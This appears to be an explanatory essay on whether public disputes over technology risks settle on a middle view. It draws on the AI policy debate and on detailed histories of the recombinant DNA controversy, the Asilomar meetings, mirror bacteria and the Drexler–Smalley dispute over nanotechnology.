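# Do disputes over the risks of new technologies converge on a middle view?

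## What is the claim that technology disputes end in a middle view?

A technology risk dispute is a lasting public disagreement over whether a technology is dangerous, how dangerous it is, or what to do about it. Mandel (2005), in *Technology Wars*, put the conflicts over genetically modified products, nuclear power and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) among the most volatile in public life. Social media and artificial intelligence (AI) have since become subjects of similar disputes. At the height of such a dispute, two camps tend to stand out, one alarmed by the technology and the other enthusiastic about it. The positions they hold at that point are the poles of the dispute.

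According to a common belief, as people become familiar with a new technology over time, most of them move from the extremes to a middle view, a position somewhere between the two. The term refers to the content of an opinion, not its tone, so someone who calmly says that a technology carries no risk at all still holds an extreme view. People now apply this belief mostly to AI, where one camp warns of human extinction and the other expects abundance.

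### Three claims in one saying

In a digest of opinion about AI, The Week (2024) stated the belief plainly. It reported that commentators usually present the technology as either the end of civilisation or a shortcut to utopia, and added that the truth, "as is so often the case with new technology", would probably lie somewhere in between.

That remark combines three claims that can be true or false separately. The historical claim is that opinions in past disputes settled between the extremes. The forecast is that opinions about AI will do the same. The truth claim is that the middle view is correct, whatever people come to think. Most people could settle on a wrong view or never accept the correct one. Even if every past dispute had settled in the middle, that would support the forecast only if AI resembles the earlier cases in the ways that matter.

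No classic statement of the belief seems to exist, and the historical version is the hardest to attribute to anyone. The Week offered no past dispute in support. Its one comparison, borrowed from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, is with cars, which never flew but became faster, safer and more efficient over fifty years. That describes how a technology developed, not how any dispute over its dangers ended. Writers who look at past disputes often describe something other than a midpoint. A contributor to The Conversation, drawing lessons for AI, recalled how nanotechnology went from a fringe idea to mainstream acceptance around the turn of the century, which sounds more like a win for the enthusiasts than a compromise.

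Frazier (2026) is a clearer advocate of the forecast. In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier wrote in May that the American debate on AI policy had undergone "a sea change" within days. In Frazier's simplified account, the debate had until then been split between accelerationists, who wanted even very capable models released rapidly, and doomers, who wanted extensive testing first. Frazier considered the collapse of that split overdue. This claim is about policy camps over a very short period, so it is weak evidence of a lasting change of opinion. Seven months earlier, a commentator in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) had said that AI policy seemed instead to be "negatively polarizing", with each side increasingly preoccupied with what the other was doing.

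The claim that the middle view is true is usually put as advice. In Project Syndicate's *Maxims for the AI Age*, the investor Reid Hoffman complained of "thesis and antithesis, but no synthesis" and asked for a more historically informed view of our tools. A writer in Quartz defended the "boring middle", pointing out that regulators stress-test banks for crises that may never come and that cities adopt earthquake codes decades before a quake. But these are examples of prudent action. Someone could agree with all of them and still believe that the chance of an AI catastrophe is tiny, or large, so they do little to show that a moderate estimate is accurate.

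Some people who reject both poles do not hold a view between them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that utopian and dystopian visions both make the mistake of treating AI as something like a separate species. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) why a "middle ground" is hard to find between their view and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) charted how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the human and organisational bottlenecks that slow its effects. They put many AI chief executives in the same corner as some of the industry's strongest critics, because both groups expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human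 ability) to remove the bottlenecks. If they are right, the two loudest camps hold similar views on the question that Kapoor and colleagues care about most, and a position halfway between those camps would be far from the one Kapoor and colleagues hold.

Any appeal to the historical record also faces a difficulty. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the prominent debates about AI's future are philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, more than disagreements about the machines. On that reading, anyone who says these disputes always end in the middle has already taken a side. In *Narratives for Nanotech*, Toumey raised a related doubt, asking whether knowledge of earlier technologies provides reliable general laws or only lets us compare a new case with a few similar ones. Toumey took the second approach, comparing nanotechnology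 with recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from one organism into another) and cold fusion because hyperbole had surrounded them too.

### Rival accounts: the panic that fades and the warning that comes true

People also tell two other stories about technology disputes, and they often confuse the first, the tech panic cycle, with the middle-view claim. Grady and Castro (2023) describe this cycle in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. It has four stages. In Trusting Beginnings, few people know the technology and fears are low, until critics raise the alarm. In Rising Panic, journalists, threatened industries and politicians amplify the fears up to a "height of hysteria". In Deflating Fears, the public uses the technology and finds it useful. In Moving On, the old fears become a joke and the alarmists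 turn to something newer.

The cycle Grady and Castro describe resembles the middle-view claim only in that the dispute quiets down. They think the alarmed were wrong, not that the alarmed and the enthusiastic meet halfway. Their examples are printed books, recorded sound and film, and the old headlines they collect are hard to defend, such as those from the 1920s that blamed jazz for suicides and murder. They conclude that legislators should hold off on rules aimed at generative AI until the panic passes.

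Grady and Castro's evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest, because all three of their histories come from the creative industries and all three are about alarms that faded. Estimating how often alarms fade would require a sample chosen without knowing the outcomes. One of the histories also doesn't fit the cycle neatly. In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians, fearing for its members' jobs, banned them from making recordings. A poll found 73 percent of Americans in favour of legal action against the union. After a Senate committee hearing, the union agreed to wind down the ban in return for royalties for its members. Grady and Castro treat this as the moment when fears deflated, but the alarmed side also gained something from the agreement. They also grant that the composer John Philip Sousa, whose 1906 attack on "mechanical music" they mostly mock, had raised a legitimate question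 about composers' rights.

The political scientist John Mueller tells the panic story on a larger scale in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). He places the fear of AI in a line of failed prophecies, from the forecast after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation to Hans Morgenthau's declaration in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards strategic nuclear war. Most of these predictions are about war rather than a technology, though weapons are central to several. Mueller too expects the dispute to end with one side turning out to have been wrong.

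The opposite story is that early warnings tend to come true, and that societies heed them too late. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency, collects such cases, including asbestos. A familiar dilemma could explain the delay. While a technology is young, people could still steer it but do not know what harm it will do; once they know, it is too entrenched to change easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on this dilemma, lists the cases in which risk has been hardest to manage: those where the causal mechanism is newly identified, where the harm depends heavily on how people and institutions respond, and where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. In those cases, it would be unsurprising for a dispute to end late and on the side of those who raised the alarm.

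So the three accounts predict different resting places for opinion, and a single well-chosen case can make any of them look like a law.

### Which question, and whose opinion

People who say a debate over a technology has "settled down" often don't specify what was settled. People can disagree about whether a technology is dangerous at all, how dangerous it is, and what anyone should do about it. Only some of these questions can have a middle answer. Whether a virus can escape from a particular laboratory is a yes-or-no question, but the number of people it would harm each year could fall between two rival estimates. A government can usually find a policy between a ban and no restrictions, but such a compromise doesn't show that anyone's estimate of the danger has changed.

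People can agree on one question about a technology and still disagree on others. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) used a set of language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. One pair is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio. Neither disputes that AI will eliminate some jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared, whether displaced workers will recover without help, and whether the situation calls for an urgent plan. A survey that asked only whether AI will destroy jobs would record them as having converged.

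The answer also depends on whose opinion is considered, since specialists, the public and governments can settle a dispute at different times, and one of them may never settle it. The usual example is adding fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay. The United States Public Health Service and the American Dental Association have backed it since the early 1950s, and only a minority of scientists and dentists openly opposed it, but local citizens' groups fought it for decades. Judging by specialists alone, the dispute ended early and close to one extreme, even though it hardly ended in town referendums.

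Discussion does not necessarily bring the public to agreement. NC State's *Discussing Sci/Tech Risks Hurts Consensus Efforts* (2010) reports that people's opinions on the risks and benefits of emerging technologies became more entrenched after discussion. Governments sometimes follow specialists who have agreed among themselves. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, cite the American scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists largely agreed on concrete policy goals and built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped lay the groundwork for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. An earlier attempt at international control of atomic weapons, the Baruch Plan of 1946, had failed.

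### Closure and resolution

The word "end" is also ambiguous, a problem the philosopher Tom Beauchamp tried to clear up in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987). Beauchamp defined closure as the termination of a controversy, an outcome rather than a process. In ordinary use, "closure" covers both controversies that people resolved and those that stopped short of resolution or truth. Beauchamp therefore separated five senses, usually shortened to closure by sound argument, consensus, procedure, natural death and negotiation. He stipulated the last sense as a basis for a policy on how to close moral controversies.

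A dispute about a pesticide illustrates the differences. Sound argument closes it if the evidence shows that one answer is correct. Consensus closes it if nearly everyone comes to agree, for good reasons or bad ones. Procedure closes it if a court or agency with the authority to rule on it does so. The dispute dies a natural death if the product goes out of use and people stop caring. Negotiation closes it if manufacturers and opponents reach a deal that each can accept.

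"Resolution" properly means closure by sound argument, in which evidence or argument settles the question. The other four kinds of closure can happen without anybody learning whether the pesticide was harmful. Convergence, by contrast, is a lasting decrease in the distance between the disputants' opinions, wherever those opinions end up, and evidence, fashion or fatigue can cause it.

The parties to a dispute may disagree about which kind of closure it reached. The chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron held that very large doses of vitamin C could control cancer. Two trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit, and cancer specialists considered the question resolved. Pauling never accepted the trials as a fair test, and some sociologists of science have argued that the profession closed the dispute by denying him a platform and blocking further trials.

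How a disagreement might be resolved depends on its kind. Truong and colleagues suggest that accumulating evidence can narrow disagreements over forecasts, and that research and critical tests can narrow disagreements over causes. They suggest that disagreements over definitions and values need translation, reframing or negotiation. If they are right, data alone will not produce a middle view on whether an artificial companion counts as a friend.

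### Five outcomes, in numbers

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that a new technology will cause a disaster within fifty years. Five sceptics put it at 1%, and five worriers put it at 50%. The camps are 49 percentage points apart, and the average of all ten estimates is 25.5%, which none of the experts believes. Some years later, the dispute could be in any of five states.

| Outcome | Sceptics | Worriers | Gap (points) | What else has happened | Converged? | Closed? |
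|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled between the poles | 8% | 12% | 4 | Both camps have moved | Yes | Yes |
| Settled at one pole | 1% | 2% | 1 | The worriers have given way | Yes | Yes |
| Still divided | 2% | 45% | 43 | The argument goes on | Barely | No |
| Faded without an answer | 1% | 50% | 49 | Nobody asks any more | No | Yes |
| Ended by a rule while beliefs stay apart | 1% | 50% | 49 | All ten accept a safety rule | No | Yes |

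The middle-view claim predicts only the first outcome. The second could also happen in reverse, with the sceptics rising to 45% and the worriers staying where they were. The first two count as resolutions only if evidence or argument changed people's views. Four of the five outcomes look much the same to somebody who follows only the news, because the public argument has stopped.

Averages can also mislead. If three of the worriers adopt the sceptics' view, eight experts are at 1% and two at 50%, and the average falls to 10.8%. In the first row of the table it is 10%. A survey that published only the average would show nearly the same shift towards moderation in both cases, even though no expert holds a moderate view after the three switch sides. If instead nobody changes their mind and three worriers stop answering surveys, the average of the remaining seven is 15%, which is also well between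 the two groups' estimates. Distinguishing convergence from these cases requires the spread of the answers, and preferably the same people's answers at two dates.

The meaning of "between" also depends on the scale. In percentage points, 10% is much closer to the sceptics (9 points away) than to the worriers (40 points away), so a sceptic might fairly claim to have won. In ratios of odds, it is close to halfway, because 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which is eleven times the sceptics' starting odds of 1 to 99 and a ninth of the worriers' 1 to 1. For small probabilities of very large harms, odds are often the better guide, since going from 1% to 10% multiplies the expected damage by ten.

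Simple arithmetic can explain the last row of the table, where people who disagree widely about the danger might accept the same rule. Suppose the disaster would cost 1,000 units and a testing requirement that would prevent it would cost 5. A sceptic who puts the chance of disaster at 1% expects the requirement to save 10 units, and a worrier who puts it at 50% expects it to save 500. Both expect to come out ahead, as would anyone who puts the chance above 0.5%. Stix and Maas call such a bargain an incompletely theorized agreement, a term borrowed from lawyers, in which people settle on what to do without reconciling their reasons. They think it suits cases where the underlying disagreement is intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent, and they count the Universal Declaration of Human Rights among its achievements. Such agreement becomes harder to reach as the measure gets more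 expensive. If the only way to prevent the disaster were a ban costing 100 units, the worriers would still want it, but the sceptics would expect a net loss of 90, and the ten would be back to arguing about the probability.

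## How did the dispute over recombinant DNA end?

In the 1970s, biologists who disagreed widely about the dangers of recombinant DNA accepted one set of safety rules before anybody had measured those dangers. The rules were a compromise between a ban and no limits at all, but in their strict form they lasted only two and a half years. Most specialists then came to agree with the people who had thought the technique harmless from the start, rather than settling on a middle view.

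### Gene splicing and the fears about it

Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes how scientists splice genes. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their chromosome. A restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points, opens the loops and cuts up DNA from another organism, such as a frog. When the scientist mixes the two, some loops take up a piece of frog DNA and close again. The scientist then puts these loops into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA every time they divide. The foreign DNA is usually one gene or less, under a thousandth of the cell's DNA, so the cell is still almost entirely bacterial.

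The alarm began over a planned experiment that was never carried out. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, began work in December 1970 to find out whether the virus's DNA would multiply in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard of the plan and telephoned Berg to object.

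Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Pollack later called Berg's idea for the experiment a "pre-Hiroshima condition". The fear had some basis, because some batches of early polio vaccine, which manufacturers had grown in monkey cells, turned out to contain SV40. But the several million people who received the vaccine showed no sign of a change in cancer rates. Berg put off the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*.

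Later discussions added other fears. An inserted gene might make a harmless bacterium produce a toxin, or help it cause disease or live in new places. The foreign DNA might also pass from the bacterium into a plant or animal and alter its cells.

### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar meeting

In June 1973, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire learned that a new enzyme made it easy to splice DNA from different sources. They voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg's committee published a letter in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's own journal. It asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and experiments that linked DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. It also asked the National Institutes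 of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting. The signatories acknowledged that the danger was potential and that they had hardly any experimental data. Even so, Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that scientists universally observed the voluntary moratorium, although many disliked it.

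About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Fredrickson describes how far apart they were. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on epidemics of gut infection, had already complained in *Nature* that the letter was pompous. He and a colleague, William Smith, presented evidence that *E. coli* K-12, the strain most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the letter seven months earlier, but now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, a biologist at NIH and one of the organisers, immediately asked what had changed.

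On the cautious side, the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis wrote a minority report alone. He wanted scientists to splice animal virus DNA only in laboratories with stronger safeguards, and only once safer carriers for the DNA existed. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking the scientists to continue the moratorium until the public had a say.

Two things helped the meeting reach agreement. The first was Sydney Brenner's enthusiasm for "biological containment", which meant using bacteria, plasmids and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. People who disagreed about how dangerous an escape would be could agree that it would be less dangerous if the escaped organisms died. The second was an evening with a panel of lawyers, who described negligence suits and the possibility that the Secretary of Labor would have final authority over the rules. According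 to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

On the last morning an overwhelming majority backed Brenner's proposal: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Four or five people voted against the full provisional statement, including Watson, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of splicing with plasmids. Cohen protested that he had not seen the wording. The vote settled how research should continue but not how dangerous it was, because nobody in the room had the data to determine that.

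### Rules, a city council and Congress

Donald Fredrickson became director of NIH in 1975 and issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They prohibited some experiments and sorted the rest by presumed hazard. As Talbot describes them, each type of experiment required a level of physical containment, from P1, which resembled an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Each also required a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. K-12 counted as EK1. At the higher levels, scientists had to use further weakened versions of K-12, such as ones that depended on nutrients scarce in nature or were sensitive to sunlight and bile.

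By then the dispute had spread well beyond the specialists. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the prominent biochemist Erwin Chargaff argued that an agency that paid for most of the research could not properly regulate it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the critics included the Harvard biologists George Wald, a Nobel laureate, and Ruth Hubbard, as well as Jonathan King of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Not all the critics denied that the work had value. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in the magazine of Science for the People, described "remarkable applications and grim hazards."

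Both sides appealed to evolution. The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (1976) printed a critic's argument from a public debate that October. The critic said that evolution takes about six million years, on average, to establish a change in a single amino acid (one link in a protein chain) throughout a species, while biologists could now make whole new proteins overnight. The Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* (1977) argued on the other side that bacteria have no true species, because they already exchange genes across blurred boundaries, and that what matters is whether a strain is fit enough to thrive in a given environment. If that was right, an extra gene would not by itself turn a laboratory strain into a plague.

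The Cambridge city council held a heated, televised hearing on the day NIH issued its guidelines, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The council called for a six-month moratorium on all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the question. Talbot lists its members: a former mayor who owned a heating oil business, a community worker, a nurse, an engineer, a physician, a social worker and a professor of urban policy. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony from both sides, they recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH rules with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February. The board's members had no stake in the research, and they ended up close to the Asilomar position.

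Some objections were about misuse rather than escaping bacteria, so a P4 laboratory could not address them. Distillations describes a 1977 television appearance in which Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, sat beside Berg and called the technique an "invitation for abuse" that could lead to the genetic engineering of people.

The guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, so several members of Congress wanted a law that would cover everyone. Fredrickson counted twelve bills in the Congress of 1977–78, and Talbot counted sixteen in 1977 alone. The journalist Walter Sullivan reported that one would have allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day and another up to $50,000. None of the bills reached the floor of either house. Members disagreed about penalties and about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones, and scientists lobbied hard against the bills. By late 1977, signers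 of the 1974 letter were drafting a statement against the legislation, in which they called their own early fears about *E. coli* premature and probably unwarranted.

### The evidence that changed minds

The most important evidence concerned the K-12 strain. In June 1977, specialists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed what was known about it and agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. After half a century in laboratories, K-12 could no longer establish itself in a normal human gut, and one more gene would not restore all the abilities it had lost. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson conceded that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules should have consulted experts on infection from the beginning. Anderson and Smith had presented some of the relevant evidence to them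 at Asilomar, but the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb it.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, is the clearest example of someone who changed his mind because of evidence. In 1974 he answered Berg's letter with a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions, and he stopped some of his own experiments. He then set out to build a weakened version of K-12, and in doing so learned how hard it already was for the strain to survive. In the spring of 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson that foreign DNA in such bacteria posed no danger to people.

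The other well-known piece of evidence is an experiment that William Rowe and Malcolm Martin led at NIH. It tested one of the original fears, that a gut bacterium carrying the DNA of a tumour virus could infect an animal. They chose polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice and can cause tumours in rodents, because it made the test sensitive. They spliced the virus's DNA into carriers that multiply in weakened K-12, gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection, and checked them for infection. The team reported in *Science* in 1979 that the live bacteria had not infected the mice.

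A companion study by Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, explains part of the margin of safety. They tested the viral DNA without its protein coat. When injected, it was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at starting an infection than whole virus particles, although a thousandth of a microgram or less could still infect a mouse. When they fed mice micrograms of it, at least a thousand times as much, none became infected. The gut would therefore be a very poor route of infection for viral DNA released there by a bacterium.

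In May 1977, one lawsuit sought to stop the experiment, and another, from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, sought to halt all recombinant DNA research. In March 1978 a court refused to block the experiment.

In December 1978, NIH released revised guidelines that lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones from the rules. The guidelines also made future changes easier and expanded the NIH advisory committee to 25 voting members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. The committee then revised the rules about every three months, and the August 1982 version exempted many more experiments.

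### Did NIH design the test to reassure?

Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, does not accept that evidence settled the matter. Wright found the transcript of a 1976 meeting at which NIH scientists planned the risk tests, and a column in the online magazine Grist quotes from it. Some participants thought that bacteria able to thrive in the animals would make the test most informative, but worried about how the results would look. One said that using known pathogens would take them "politically in the wrong direction". Another wanted a "slick New York Times kind of experiment", and a third said of the choice, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology". The group settled on weakened bacteria.

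The team published in *Science* and reported no infection from the live bacteria. The column overstates the evidence when it claims that even the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours and that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal.

The quotations are still awkward for NIH. A test with a feeble strain would be expected to give a negative result whether or not a hardier strain would be dangerous, so that result says little about gene splicing in general. The test was still relevant, though, because most laboratories were using K-12. It addressed the risk that most researchers were actually running, and the guidelines relaxed the rules mainly for work with that strain. The polyoma result also seems to have mattered less than its admirers or critics have supposed, because the Falmouth workshop came before the 1978 revision and the papers in *Science* came after it. Preliminary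 findings may have circulated earlier, but the case for loosening the rules did not depend on them.

Wright (2016) argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* that social interests, including those of governments, companies and scientists, settled the issues, and that solving technical problems did not. Interests help explain when the controls fell. Bacteria first made a human hormone in 1977, and a biotechnology industry was forming. In Britain, trade unionists representing laboratory workers sat on the advisory committee, and policy differed from that of the United States until 1978. Worries about international competition then brought the two countries' policies together. But governments and companies had no obvious power over what specialists in gut infections thought of K-12. Interests probably explain much of the speed with which the controls fell, but less of the change in expert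 opinion.

### Where opinion came to rest

Twenty years after Asilomar, Berg and Singer recalled that some scientists and officials had been sure the research risked disaster, while others had thought it harmless. By 1995, they wrote, the "overwhelming assessment" was that the people who saw no danger had been right. Scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and had found that genes also move between species in nature. Most recombinant DNA experiments were by then free of regulation, and good high schools taught the technique. Berg and Singer had done the most to raise the alarm, so this was a plain admission that they had overestimated the risk.

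Their change of mind had begun much earlier. By the start of 1979 Singer was complaining that the rules were not loosening quickly enough. In 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers supported proposals to abolish the advisory committee and make the guidelines voluntary. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on that committee, recounts this in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Fredrickson rejected the proposals and kept the committee, but he relaxed the rules further. The enthusiasts did not get everything they wanted on policy. NIH still requires its grantees to follow the guidelines, and the riskier experiments still need approval.

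Not all the critics gave way. Hubbard went on opposing much of genetic engineering for decades, and opponents of genetically modified crops took up some of the old arguments. The technique has also done harm in ways that people did not originally fear. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania after doctors gave him an engineered virus. His death was a failure of medical research, though, and nobody has traced an epidemic to an engineered bacterium.

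The dispute resembled a version of the previous section's example in which the ten imaginary experts first accept a common rule while their estimates stay far apart, and the worriers then lower theirs from 50% to 2%. Evidence resolved the specialists' dispute over K-12. The wider public argument about tampering with life mostly faded without an answer as the research became routine. The middle position of 1975, that research should proceed under strict containment, was a decision about how to act before the danger was known, and few people settled on a middle estimate of the danger once they knew more.

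The later absence of hazards does not show that the caution was foolish. Fredrickson insisted that nobody should judge Asilomar by it, because the participants could not have known of it. Walters estimates that the caution delayed research by two or three years at most, and argues that the scientists' candour earned them public trust. Fredrickson also pointed out that the rules, by restricting experiments, slowed the work that could have shown how large the risks were.

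### What Asilomar left out

The published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), gives the meeting's purpose as reviewing scientific progress and discussing how to deal with potential biohazards. Berg and Singer say the organisers deliberately left out the ethics of altering plants, animals and people, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses seemed remote. The organisers also left out biological weapons. Commercial use was already close, since Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Herbert Boyer's plasmid technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Within about twenty years, religious leaders from 80 faiths and denominations were campaigning against patents on human genes and engineered animals.

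In February 2025 several hundred people returned to Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting. This time the agenda included biological weapons, the combination of AI with biotechnology, organisms meant for release outside the laboratory, and a newer subject, mirror life. Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to build mirror cells, warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape immune systems, predators and viruses, which all work by recognising the shapes of molecules, and so might spread with little to stop it. They recommended that nobody create one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

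Nobody had made a mirror bacterium, and the signatories thought it would take at least a decade. Critics doubted that the cell would be as hard to fight as the signatories feared, and worried that restrictions would spread to mirror-image molecules, some of which could make useful drugs. As in 1974, researchers were asking for restraint over a harm that nobody had observed. But biologists in the 1970s learned that K-12 was safe largely by working with it, at first under strict containment and then with less and less. Those who fear mirror bacteria think that a single escape could be irreversible, and they do not trust any laboratory to prevent one. If they are right, evidence would have to come from theory and from studies of separate mirror molecules, which would probably persuade determined sceptics more slowly than years of uneventful experiments with K-12 did.

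## Why did the alarm over nanotechnology fade?

Around 2000, some technologists feared that a device smaller than a cell might one day copy itself without limit and destroy the living world. Like mirror bacteria, such devices did not exist, so nobody could run experiments on them as biologists in the 1970s could on K-12. The alarm faded mainly because the devices never appeared and the public lost interest, while specialists still disagreed about whether anyone could build them. Regulators instead took up a narrower question about the fine particles that manufacturers were already putting into products such as sunscreen.

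### One word for two technologies

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of a few atoms. When the engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s, he was referring to a technology that did not yet exist. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "molecular assemblers", devices that would build objects by moving reactive molecules into exact positions. He thought assemblers could make almost any product cheaply and cleanly, and could also make more assemblers. Drexler was an enthusiast, and in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) he recalled sketching a worst case only because the public might otherwise be too taken with the benefits to think about the dangers.

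By 2003 scientists and companies were using the word "nanotechnology" for a wide range of mostly unrelated work. Much of it was on materials, such as fine particles for cosmetics and coatings, or carbon nanotubes (sheets of carbon atoms rolled into tiny cylinders). Drexler renamed his own idea "molecular manufacturing", but people still used "nanotechnology" for both. The New Atlantis (2004), a journal of technology and society, argued that politicians in Washington who praised nanotechnology's industrial potential had Drexler's vision in mind, rather than products such as stain-free trousers. Drexler complained that researchers in the other fields, eager not to be associated with his worst case, had begun to deny that his machines were possible.

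### Grey goo

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the worst case to a wide audience with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired (Joy, 2000). He argued that robots, engineered organisms and "nanobots" are dangerous because they can copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but if a machine and all its copies each made one copy an hour, there would be more than 16 million machines after a day.

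Joy quoted Drexler's description of artificial "bacteria" that could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People in the field called this the grey goo problem. Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could cause it.

Joy had enjoyed Drexler's book in the 1980s, but physicists later convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. Then, in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy now judged the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years". This went well beyond the evidence, because a molecule that works as a circuit element cannot build anything, let alone copy itself. By 2020, when the twenty years ended, no one had built an assembler.

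### Drexler and Smalley on the chemistry

Drexler's best-known scientific opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. Smalley campaigned for a national research programme in nanotechnology and thought its benefits almost limitless. But he believed that assemblers were physically impossible and that talk of their dangers threatened public support for the field. The main scientific dispute over the danger was therefore between two people who were enthusiastic about nanotechnology. Chemical & Engineering News published their four letters in December 2003 as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by its editor (Baum, 2003).

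Smalley had set out his objection in Scientific American two years earlier. He argued that an assembler would need to hold every atom in a reaction to control it. Its "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, do precise chemistry without gripping each atom. An assembler would bring whole molecules together in the right position, and each atom would stay bonded to its neighbours, as in any reaction.

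Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but argued that it counted against Drexler's assembler. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water, and living things do not make steel, aluminium or crystals of silicon. He concluded that an assembler with enzyme-like tools could make little beyond the materials of living things. He overstated enzymes' dependence on water, since some also work in organic solvents. Smalley also asked what chemistry Drexler's tool would use if it worked without water, since he said such a chemistry had eluded chemists for centuries.

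In his second letter, Drexler dropped the biological comparison and described a factory. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, so they would not depend on random motion in a liquid. Molecules would meet only where the machinery put them, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. The machinery would also speed up the wanted reactions by holding molecules in the best alignment while they vibrated against each other more than a trillion times a second. Drexler expected such a system to carry out millions of steps a second, as reliably as a computer performs switching operations. To support this, he cited calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems* and the metals, diamond and nanotubes that chemists already make by other means.

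Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together does produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. Many atoms have to move together along a particular path, and an arm that can move in only a few directions cannot guide them all. Only something like an enzyme can do that, and he thought any such system would need a liquid. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably by positioning alone.

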